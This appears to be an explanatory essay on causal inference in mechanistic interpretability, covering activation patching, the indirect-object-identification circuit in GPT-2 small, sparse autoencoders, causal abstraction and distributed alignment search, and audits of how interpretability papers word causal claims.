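# Causal inference in mechanistic interpretability: which assumptions hold inside neural networks and how to check them

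## The assumptions behind causal claims, and what is different about a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. They test their explanations by changing components, the parts of the network they can alter separately, and observing the output. For example, if a component of a language model carries the information about who receives a gift in a sentence, overwriting that component should change the name the model predicts.

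An explanation of this kind is a causal claim, and economists, epidemiologists and other social scientists have argued for decades about what such claims require. A causal conclusion always depends on assumptions as well as data, and the researcher has to state those assumptions and, where possible, check them. Interpretability researchers have adopted the vocabulary of these fields more readily than the habit of stating and checking assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them in passing. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, so the audit doesn't show how common this omission is, but the sample includes some of the field's best-known work.

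### Potential outcomes, graphs and the do-operator

*Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient, Joyce, who would live four more years with a standard treatment and one more year with a new surgery. These two numbers are her potential outcomes, and the causal effect of the surgery is the difference between them, a loss of three years. Her doctors will see only one of the two outcomes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and most of their methods for causal inference are ways to work around it.

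$Y(t)$ is the outcome a unit would have under treatment $t$, where a unit is whatever receives the treatment, such as a patient, a school, or a firm. Since nobody can observe the effect $Y(1) - Y(0)$ for a single unit, researchers estimate an average effect by comparing treated units with untreated ones. This comparison misleads when the two groups already differed before treatment.

Suppose a job-training programme has no effect on wages. Half the people in a town are motivated and earn 30,000 a year, and the other half earn 20,000. If 80 per cent of the motivated people and 20 per cent of the others sign up, trained people will earn 28,000 on average and untrained people 22,000. This gap comes entirely from motivation. Motivation here is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other.

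A structural causal model, the formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, turns such a story into equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value as a function of its direct causes:

$$T = f(M, U_T), \qquad Y = g(T, M, U_Y)$$

Here $M$ is motivation, $T$ is training, $Y$ is wages, and the $U$ terms stand for everything the model leaves out. The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects: $M \to T$, $M \to Y$ and $T \to Y$. The intervention $do(T=1)$ replaces the equation for $T$ with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. $P(Y \mid T=1)$ is the distribution of wages among people who chose training, while $P(Y \mid do(T=1))$ is the distribution of wages if everyone were trained. In the example, the average wage is 28,000 under the first distribution and 25,000 under the second.

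A researcher who has recorded motivation can get from the survey data to the second quantity, by looking at trained people within each motivation group and then averaging over the groups:

$$P(Y \mid do(T=t)) = \sum_m P(Y \mid T=t, M=m)\,P(M=m)$$

Suppose that in a second town motivation is irrelevant, half the people train, and training lifts the share of people on the higher wage from 20 to 80 per cent. Its records of training and wages would look exactly like the first town's, so a researcher who has not recorded motivation could not tell the two towns apart with any sample size. Identification means showing that the evidence, together with the stated assumptions, allows only one answer to the question.

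### Five assumptions

*Causal Foundation Models* (2026) lists the usual assumptions as ignorability (also called no unmeasured confounding), positivity and the "stable unit treatment value assumption". *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) splits the last into consistency and no interference. Researchers who want to infer the graph itself from data also assume faithfulness. Each of these assumptions can fail in the training programme.

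- *Consistency*: the treatment has one well-defined version, so that the outcome a treated person shows is that person's potential outcome under it. This fails if "training" was a two-day workshop in one district and a year's apprenticeship in the next.
- *No interference between units*: one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. This fails if trained workers take jobs that untrained workers would otherwise have got.
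- *No unmeasured confounding*: among people who are alike on everything the researcher measured, who gets the treatment is unrelated to their potential outcomes. This fails if motivated people enrol and nobody recorded motivation.
- *Positivity*: every kind of person in the study had some chance of receiving each treatment value. This fails if the programme turns away everyone over sixty, because the data then contain no trained people of that age.
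- *Faithfulness*: every independence in the data reflects a missing connection, not effects that cancel. This fails if training raises wages by adding skills and lowers them by exactly as much by keeping people out of work for a year. The data would show no link between training and wages, though training affects wages in two ways.

A randomised trial prevents confounding and ensures positivity because a coin flip assigns the treatment. It doesn't fix a vaguely defined treatment or prevent trained workers from displacing untrained ones.

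### Patching one activation in a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position the network keeps a running total, the residual stream, and every component takes its input from that total and adds its output back to it. A layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as

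$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input tokens and their positions, and $\text{Attn}_k$ is the summed output of the heads in layer $k$. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can take out one head's contribution and put another in its place without touching the terms already there. After the last layer the network converts the total at the final position into logits, one raw score for each possible next token. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers number both from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

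The running example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a test case and found that, across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for the same model, roughly 80 per cent, probably because it also counts an answer as wrong when some third word scores highest.

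Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, then runs the rest of the network. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) breaks it into three runs. The prompt pair below comes from *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for TransformerLens, a software library that many interpretability researchers use. The outcome is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

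1. Clean run. Feed in "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and save the activations. The difference is +3.34, which makes "Mary" about 28 times as probable as "John".
2. Corrupted run. Change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". The difference is −3.20.
3. Patched run. Feed in the corrupted prompt again, overwrite the activation of one chosen component with its saved clean value, and let every later step compute as usual. Record the new difference.

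To compare components, researchers put the result on a scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A patch that does nothing scores 0 and a patch that restores the clean behaviour scores 1. For this pair the denominator is 6.54, so a patched difference of +0.07 would give a score of 0.5. A patch can also score below 0 if it moves the difference further from the clean value, or above 1 if it overshoots that value.

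The notebook applies this to the residual stream at every layer and position, averaging over eight prompts. The set-up determines some of the scores, so they serve as a check on the code. Before the first layer, patching at the second name recreates the clean prompt and has to score 1. Positions before that name have to score 0 at every layer, because information in GPT-2 only flows forwards. The other scores show that patching at the second name restores nearly all of the behaviour until layer 7, and that the effect moves to the last word, "to", over layers 7 and 8.

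Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch only traces the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts above contain two people, a gift and a repeated name. Components that respond only to those shared facts will score near zero, even if the network depends on them heavily. Replacing the second "John" with a new name such as "Alice" removes the repetition, so a patch between the original prompt and the changed one picks up components that detect whether any name occurs twice.

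### The IOI circuit

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues traced one for IOI by working backwards from the logits, looking at each stage for earlier heads that affected those already found. They found 26 heads in seven groups, which together identify the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

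| Group | Heads | Job in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", find the first one and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of the token after the first "John" |
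| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the last position and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when researchers disable the Name Movers |

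Patching shows that the network's choice of name depends heavily on the four S-Inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary IOI prompts but replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on prompts in which the two names had swapped roles. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the network favoured the wrong name about as strongly as it had favoured the right one.

The circuit is also less clearly defined and less complete than the table suggests. Only four of the eight Backup Name Movers behave much like Name Movers in the intact network, and Wang and colleagues call their cut-off for the group arbitrary. The circuit leaves out the MLPs, although the 26 heads depend on them. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of those later MLPs together destroyed the behaviour.

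Faithfulness means different things in causal discovery and in circuit analysis. In causal discovery, it is the assumption that no effects in the system under study cancel so exactly that they hide a connection. Wang and colleagues use the same word for one of the scores they gave their circuit, which evaluates an explanation of the system. It measures how closely the circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour when the heads outside it are ablated. Ablating a component means removing its contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average or to a value from another input. A network with two heads that cancel each other violates the assumption, but a circuit that includes both heads can still reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly.

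Interventions of this sort are fairly recent. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), most work on language models in the 2010s looked for correlations between activations and properties of the text, and experiments that forced neurons on or off began to appear around 2017. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues used Pearl's causal mediation analysis to study gender bias, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators, variables through which a cause affects an outcome. In 2021 Atticus Geiger and colleagues compared swapped activations in a network with the matching swaps in a hand-written algorithm, and the IOI circuit followed a year later. By mid-2024, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers were training sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters. These auxiliary models rewrite activations as sums of a few learned elements,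 which gave researchers a new kind of component to intervene on. The terminology never settled, and "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" can all mean activation patching. But the core idea has changed little, and *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the methods for non-experts, still presents patching as an application of causal mediation analysis.

### What a network makes easier

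A neural network's code specifies its causal graph, whereas economists have to argue for theirs. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat the network's computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) writes a small example as a structural causal model with one equation per step. A function $f_1$ computes the first layer's activations $H_1$ from the input $X$, a second function $f_2$ computes the next layer's activations $H_2$ from $H_1$, and a third computes the output $Y$ from $H_2$.

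Unlike the equations for training and wages, the network's equations have no $U$ terms inside the system. The input comes from outside, and once the researcher has fixed the input and the intervention, the output has only one possible value. The researcher can also carry out the do-operator directly. Patching the second layer is $do(H_2 = h)$, because the program discards what $f_2$ computed and uses $h$ instead.

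Researchers can also run the same prompt twice. *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference* notes that with computer programs in general, a researcher can see the other potential outcome by changing the line that sets the treatment and running the program again. For the corrupted prompt about the shops, the unpatched outcome is −3.20 and the patched outcome is the result of the third run. Both outcomes belong to the same unit, so their difference is the effect of the patch on that one prompt, a kind of individual effect that Joyce's doctors could never measure.

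Most of the five assumptions then seem easy to satisfy, provided the claim is narrow enough. One such claim is that overwriting head 9.9's output with its value from the clean prompt changes the logit difference on the corrupted prompt by a certain amount. The researcher chooses which activation to overwrite and can set it to any value the machine can store, so nothing about the prompt can influence which runs are treated. The weights stay frozen, so a run on one prompt doesn't affect the next. The treatment has one version because the claim specifies the exact replacement value. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* similarly concludes that the identifying assumptions usually hold by construction in controlled experiments in training models. Researchers don't need the faithfulness assumption to draw arrows that they can read from the code, but they do need it when they take the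 absence of an effect to mean the absence of a role.

### Why "honesty" is still hard

The graph that comes with the code has nodes such as "output of head 9.9 at the last position", but no node for honesty. In the talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Atticus Geiger likens a network to a hurricane or a brain, a system with so many densely connected microvariables that people can understand it only by grouping them into a few macrovariables. The grouping is a hypothesis that researchers must supply themselves, even with full access to the microvariables. Geiger proposes testing it with causal abstraction, which checks whether interventions on a simple algorithm and the corresponding interventions on the network have matching results.

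Suppose a researcher finds a direction in activation space and shows that adding it makes a model give true answers more often. The experiment directly measures the effect of adding that vector on those prompts. Saying that the vector represents honesty is a further claim, and it faces the same difficulties as causal claims outside neural networks. The honest answers in the researcher's examples may also have been the cautious ones, in which case caution confounds honesty just as motivation confounded training. "More honesty" might correspond to many different vectors with different effects, so the treatment would no longer have a single version. The altered activation may also be one that no real input would produce.

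Mueller and colleagues raise the same worry about refusals. An internal representation of toxicity may mediate a model's refusal, or the model may be responding to something that merely tends to accompany toxic requests, such as the mention of a demographic group. The model is much more likely to behave well on unfamiliar prompts in the first case. Barez and colleagues point out that even a direction that turns refusals on and off may not be the network's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

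This kind of doubt arises even in the IOI task, which has only two names and a one-word answer. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* discusses the residual-stream result described above, in which the effect of a patch moves from the second name to the last word over layers 7 and 8. The network might detect the repetition at the second name and send that information forward, or it could just as well send the name itself forward and compare it with the earlier names at the end. Both algorithms would produce the same patching result, because the patch shows where information about the second name goes but not what the network does with it.

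In an experiment that bears on the choice, Wang and colleagues patched in the S-Inhibition heads' activations from prompts that kept the same repeated name but swapped the positions of the two names in the opening clause. If those heads carried only the name, the patch should have made no difference, but the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. Much of what the heads pass on is therefore the position where the repeated name first occurred. This fits the network having already found the repetition by that stage.

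## Stating the causal claim and choosing its variables

Suppose a researcher claims that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small is responsible for naming the person who receives the gift. One test would set the head's output to zero, and another would replace it with the head's output on a different prompt. The researcher could measure the effect on a single prompt or average it over thousands. These tests measure different quantities and can give different answers, so before running any of them, the researcher has to state the estimand (the exact quantity to measure), the interventions the study may use, and the assumptions that connect the measurement with the claim.

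For head 9.9 the estimand could be

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\Big[\,Y\big(x;\ do(H = h(x'))\big) - Y(x)\,\Big]$$

where $x$ is an IOI prompt, $x'$ is another prompt paired with it, $H$ is the head's output at the last position, $h(x')$ is the value of that output on $x'$, and $Y$ is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average runs over a stated collection of prompt pairs.

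The choice of $x'$ changes what the experiment measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that if $x'$ swaps one of the names for a random name, the experiment measures how the model prefers the recipient to a random person, which is a different task from producing the recipient's name.

The permitted interventions determine which explanations a study can distinguish. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. The paper uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot separate. For example, if every patch in a study changes both the repeated name and its position, "this head passes on the name" and "this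 head passes on the position" stay in the same class however many prompts the researcher runs.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence from one level isn't enough to answer questions on the level above. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a model that refuses some harmful requests.

At the level of association, the researcher only observes. They collect activations $h$ on many prompts, note whether the model refused ($y = 1$) or complied ($y = 0$), and check whether the activations predict refusal ($P(y \mid h) \neq P(y)$). A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. If the probe succeeds, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because the network may never use the information the probe picked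 up. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who found that a probe's accuracy on a property isn't correlated with how much the property matters to the network's own task.

At the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites the activations with a chosen value $\tilde h$ and compares $P(y \mid do(h = \tilde h))$ with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference supports the claim that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, since other components might have the same effect. It also doesn't show that the intervention will work against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training).

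A counterfactual question concerns one case that has already happened. For example, if a jailbreak $x_0$ produced activations $h_0$ and a harmful answer $y_0$, we can ask which change to $h_0$ would have made the model refuse $x_0$. The answer covers only that run, and extending it to other prompts takes further assumptions.

### What rerunning the network settles

Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about language models are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their argument rests on Pearl's recipe for answering counterfactual questions, which they apply to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". What would it have written if its layer 5 activation had taken the value it takes on "The Colosseum is in"? The recipe has three steps:

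1. Abduction: infer from what happened the unobserved factors that lay behind this particular case.
2. Action: set the variable to its new value.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome, holding the inferred factors fixed.

According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary activation patching carries out only the action, because it lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction require.

This is a serious obstacle in medicine but much less of one for a network, whose equations contain no unobserved factors to infer. The network's own code is the structural model, so loading the same weights and prompt completes the abduction, and running the remaining layers completes the prediction. When a claim names an exact activation and an exact replacement value, a patched run gives the counterfactual outcome for that prompt, and anyone with the weights can check it. For the jailbreak question, a researcher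 who has found a change of activation that seems to produce a refusal can confirm or refute it with one more run.

Chat models usually pick each token at random according to its predicted probability, so the researcher must also save the random numbers or make the claim about probabilities instead of words. A verified counterfactual can be trivial. If the researcher replaces all of layer 5's activations, at every token, with those from the Colosseum prompt, the later layers receive the same input as they would on that prompt, so the output has to match. Patching only the last token of the landmark's name would be more informative.

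Several other kinds of counterfactual remain open after any number of reruns.

- *Concepts.* "If the model had recognised the request as harmful, it would have refused." The code has no variable for recognising harm. Many activation patterns might qualify, and some might lead to refusal while others don't.
- *Necessity.* "Without the Name Mover heads, the model would not have said 'Mary'." The answer depends on what replaces the heads' output and on whether the Backup Name Movers may react. Each full specification has a definite answer, but the sentence doesn't choose between them.
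- *Other prompts.* A change that would have stopped one jailbreak may do nothing to the next.
- *Training.* "If the developers had left these documents out of the training data, the model would have refused." Checking this means training another model.

Joshi and colleagues are therefore right about most of the counterfactuals people care about, but too pessimistic about those that concern specific activations. Claims about concepts still need a definition of the variable in terms of activations, which running the network again can't provide.

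### Neurons, heads, subspaces and features

A researcher can describe the same network with many sets of variables. Mueller and colleagues compare the main options in their survey of mediators, where "neuron" means a single number in an activation vector.

| Variable | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | There are few enough to test every one | It carries many kinds of information, so an effect explains little |
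| Attention head | GPT-2 small has only 144, and each moves information between positions | Most heads do several jobs, and others may compensate when one is missing |
| Neuron | It is the smallest built-in unit and easy to test | It often responds to several unrelated things |
| Set of neurons | It can capture a concept that several neurons share | $n$ neurons form $2^n$ possible sets |
| Learned subspace | It can capture a concept spread over many neurons in any proportions | Finding it usually takes a hypothesis or labelled examples |
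| SAE feature | The researcher needs no hypothesis in advance | It depends on an auxiliary model and that model's settings |

Subspaces and SAE features aren't parts of the original network. A direction in activation space is a weighted sum of neurons, such as $0.8a_1 - 0.6a_2$, and a subspace is a set of several directions. Researchers turned to them because networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, with each concept stored along its own direction and the directions overlapping. Because there are infinitely many directions, a training procedure has to choose the weights, and Mueller and colleagues warn that this procedure can introduce its own confounds.

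A sparse autoencoder chooses directions without any labels. Its encoder $\phi$ turns an activation $a$ into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and its decoder $\psi$ tries to rebuild $a$ from that list. Training minimises

$$\|a - \psi(\phi(a))\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\phi(a)\|_1$$

The squared term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the other term penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Neither term includes the network's output. A feature may therefore have a clear meaning and still have no effect on the output, so researchers have to intervene on the feature to find out whether it has one.

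As Joshi and colleagues stress, the objective also doesn't single out one set of features, because different sets can score about equally well. Lin and Liu describe evidence from Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, and features in the larger one could be broken into simpler parts. So a researcher who chooses the autoencoder's size also chooses which variables can be studied.

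Mueller, Geiger and colleagues compared these options. They defined causal variables for tasks that included IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and measured how well each method located those variables inside language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace to match a specified variable, did best. SAE features did no better than plain neurons. Distributed alignment search had the advantage of training on the variables in question, but plain neurons didn't, so failing to beat neurons is a poor result for SAE features. SAE features may still be useful for finding concepts that no researcher had thought to define. Methods that went beyond weighted sums of neurons improved the scores substantially in a follow-up competition, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

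### Causal abstraction

To claim that some set of activations stands for a variable in an algorithm, a researcher needs a test of what "stands for" means. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose causal abstraction as that test. Take a network $\mathcal{L}$ and a simple algorithm $\mathcal{H}$, both written as causal models, and an alignment map $\tau$ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. In the version that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use, $\mathcal{H}$ is an abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ if

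$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $I \leftarrow i$ that the map covers. On the left, the researcher intervenes in the network and translates the result. On the right, they translate the input and the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The two routes must always end in the same place.

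Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in $V_1$ and the second in $V_2$, then checks that both are 1. The network computes

$$H_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad H_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

and answers "true" when $H_1 + H_2 - 1.8$ is above zero. It gets all four inputs right. Does $H_1$ stand for $V_1$?

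We run the network on the base input $(0,1)$, but give $H_1$ the value it has on the source input $(1,1)$. The same swap in the algorithm sets $V_1$ to 1 while $V_2$ stays at 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". In the network, $H_1$ becomes 0.60 and $H_2$ stays at 0.94. Their sum minus 1.8 is −0.26, so the network outputs "false". Under this alignment, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network, even though their outputs match on every ordinary input.

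The problem is the choice of variables. Rotating the pair $(H_1, H_2)$ back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates $Y_1 = x_1$ and $Y_2 = x_2$. Swapping $Y_1$ and rotating forwards again gives $H_1 = 0.60$ and $H_2 = 1.28$. Their sum minus 1.8 is 0.08, so the network outputs "true" as predicted. The network does implement the algorithm, but each of the algorithm's variables is spread over both neurons.

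Large networks rarely pass such a test on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's output after swap } n = \text{algorithm's output after swap } n\big]$$

The tiny network also shows why a high IIA should be compared with a baseline. There are 16 pairs of base and source inputs. With the rotation, swapping the coordinate for $V_1$ gives the predicted answer on all 16. Swapping the unrotated neuron $H_1$ gives the predicted answer on 15, an IIA of 94 per cent, even though that alignment is wrong. A swap that did nothing would score 75 per cent, because the algorithm's answer changes for only 4 of the 16 pairs.

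### Distributed alignment search

In the tiny network, a person can work out the right rotation from the weights. In a language model with hundreds or thousands of neurons per layer, the rotation has to be learned through training, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates.

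One hypothesis is that GPT-2 small solves IOI by using a variable $P$ to record whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then outputting the name in the other position. A DAS study of this hypothesis would go as follows.

1. Choose a location, such as the residual stream at the last word after layer 8, and a number of dimensions $k$ for the variable.
2. Run a base prompt, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and a source prompt, "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave the ball to". Save their activations $h_b$ and $h_s$. $P$ is "first" for the base and "second" for the source.
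3. Rotate both activations with a matrix $R$, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back. If $D$ is the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the new activation is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big((I - D)\,R\,h_b + D\,R\,h_s\big)$$

4. Put $h'$ into the base run and compute the rest of the network. With $P$ changed to "second", the algorithm predicts the name in first place, "John".
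5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to make the predicted name more probable, and repeat over many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.
6. Compute the IIA on new pairs that played no part in training.

Using different names in the two prompts makes the test stricter. If the swapped coordinates carried the repeated name itself, they would bring "Tom" into a sentence about John and Mary, which should not make the network's answer switch to "John".

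The researcher still has to choose $k$, the number of dimensions to swap, by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, a version that learns $k$ along with the rotation, and applies it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on small networks trained to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With 16 neurons per layer, DAS found an alignment with this algorithm in the first layer with an IIA of 100 per cent, while a search over groups of whole neurons reached only 60 per cent. Another algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons at the end, also solves the task perfectly, but its IIA stayed at about 52 per cent, close to chance.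 Geiger, Wu and colleagues reported the best of three attempts and computed the scores on the same data they used to train the rotation, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

Their other experiment shows how easily a researcher can mislabel a variable. They took BERT, an earlier language model from Google, after training on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. For instance, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word implies the other, again with an IIA of 100 per cent. But Geiger, Wu and colleagues could split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The network had stored the two words but had not yet computed the relation between them at that point. The same check found no such split in the object-comparing networks,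 which supports the claim that they store whether a pair matches.

A perfect IIA therefore shows that the subspace responds to swaps as the variable would. It doesn't show that the variable's name is the best description of the subspace. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) argues that it also doesn't show that the algorithm is the only one that fits.

### Are causal variables subjective?

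All of these methods need someone to propose the variables. Some critics argue that this step comes before causal inference and can't be settled by it. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made a similar point about obesity. Dieting, surgery and illness all change weight but affect survival differently, so obesity has no single version as a treatment. The mathematics of causal inference doesn't determine which version to study.

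The claim "this head makes the model truthful" also leaves its variable undefined. Truthfulness could mean stating facts correctly, admitting ignorance, or saying what the model's other outputs suggest it has stored. Each definition would give the training examples different labels and might pick out a different direction in the model's activations. In practice, researchers judge whether a variable is right by reading examples and checking that they match the intended concept.

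Automatic methods for choosing variables still depend on researchers' judgement. Researchers choose to reward sparsity in an autoencoder and choose its size. They also choose to restrict the alignment map in DAS to rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this restriction can't simply be dropped, because with no limit on the alignment map, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm.

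Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that a set of variables should be judged by how well it predicts the network's behaviour on inputs not used to choose it. They compare this with testing a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the child can do this with shapes and faces but not with arrows, "sameness" was the wrong name for what the child had learned. They also point to a language-model study by Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), in which locating causal variables helped predict whether a model would still answer correctly on altered versions of a task. One task asked whether a price lay between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira.

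Testing predictions on new prompts is a good answer to the worry that one choice of variables is as good as another. Researchers can derive predictions from different definitions of honesty for the same new prompts and see which predictions fail. If honesty and caution went together in the original examples, the new ones should separate them by including lies told cautiously and true statements made recklessly.

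Researchers still have to judge which new inputs matter and which differences in behaviour count, and Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a good explanation depends on what its users want to know. Researchers can at least make their choices open to challenge by publishing the definition of each variable and the examples they labelled by it, so that others can relabel the examples and check whether the result still holds.

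### What published papers do

Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers in the field and rated the method and the wording of each claim on Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual). They classed probing as association and activation patching as intervention. For wording, they classed "correlates with" as associational, "mediates" as interventional, and "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. In 53.5 per cent of the claims, the wording was on a higher level than the method. Most of these were one level too high, typically a patching result described as "the circuit", and 12.4 per cent of all claims were two levels too high.

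The figure is less precise than its decimal place suggests. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, marked the claims under human supervision, and Joshi and colleagues then had seven models repeat the marking from fixed instructions. The share of claims worded at a higher level than their evidence ranged from 34 to 66 per cent depending on the model. Agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 they had set in advance. Hedges such as "may encode" did not change how a claim was marked.

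The result also depends heavily on how words like "encodes" are classified. "Encodes" counts as a counterfactual claim in the marking instructions, but "X encodes Y" is an example of an associational claim in the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers. A reader who followed the checklist would count fewer mismatches. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how a reader could misunderstand the wording and that it isn't evidence against the findings themselves. On that reading, about half of the claims they sampled could be interpreted as stronger than the evidence allows.

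Lin and Liu found no section on identification assumptions in any of ten papers, or in a set of thirty papers coded by two people. They also looked for papers that use a validation score, such as circuit faithfulness or IIA, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions under which the score would support it. Five of the ten papers did this fully and three did it partly. Of the thirty, 19 did it under a strict rule for settling disagreements between the coders, and 26 did under a lenient one.

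The audit of thirty papers adds less than its size suggests, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. Abstracts rarely list a paper's sections, so this audit couldn't have detected a section on assumptions in the main text. The ten-paper audit, in which a single coder searched the main texts, is better evidence on that point. The larger audit's two coders agreed on whether a paper had disclosed any assumptions for only 57 per cent of papers, and their agreement after allowing for chance was 0.26. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, which is plausible, but a vague coding rule would produce the same disagreement.

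Neither group drew a random sample, so neither result gives a rate for the field as a whole.

### A disclosure rule, applied to one IOI claim

Lin and Liu propose that a paper should do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. Name the identification strategy, meaning the kind of evidence that is supposed to settle the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each.
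4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

They sketch an application to the IOI circuit that assumes the circuit includes every pathway for the task, patching doesn't activate parallel circuits, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. Writing these assumptions down shows how much a claim about the whole circuit requires. The first assumption is doubtful, since the circuit's 26 heads depend on MLPs that the circuit leaves out.

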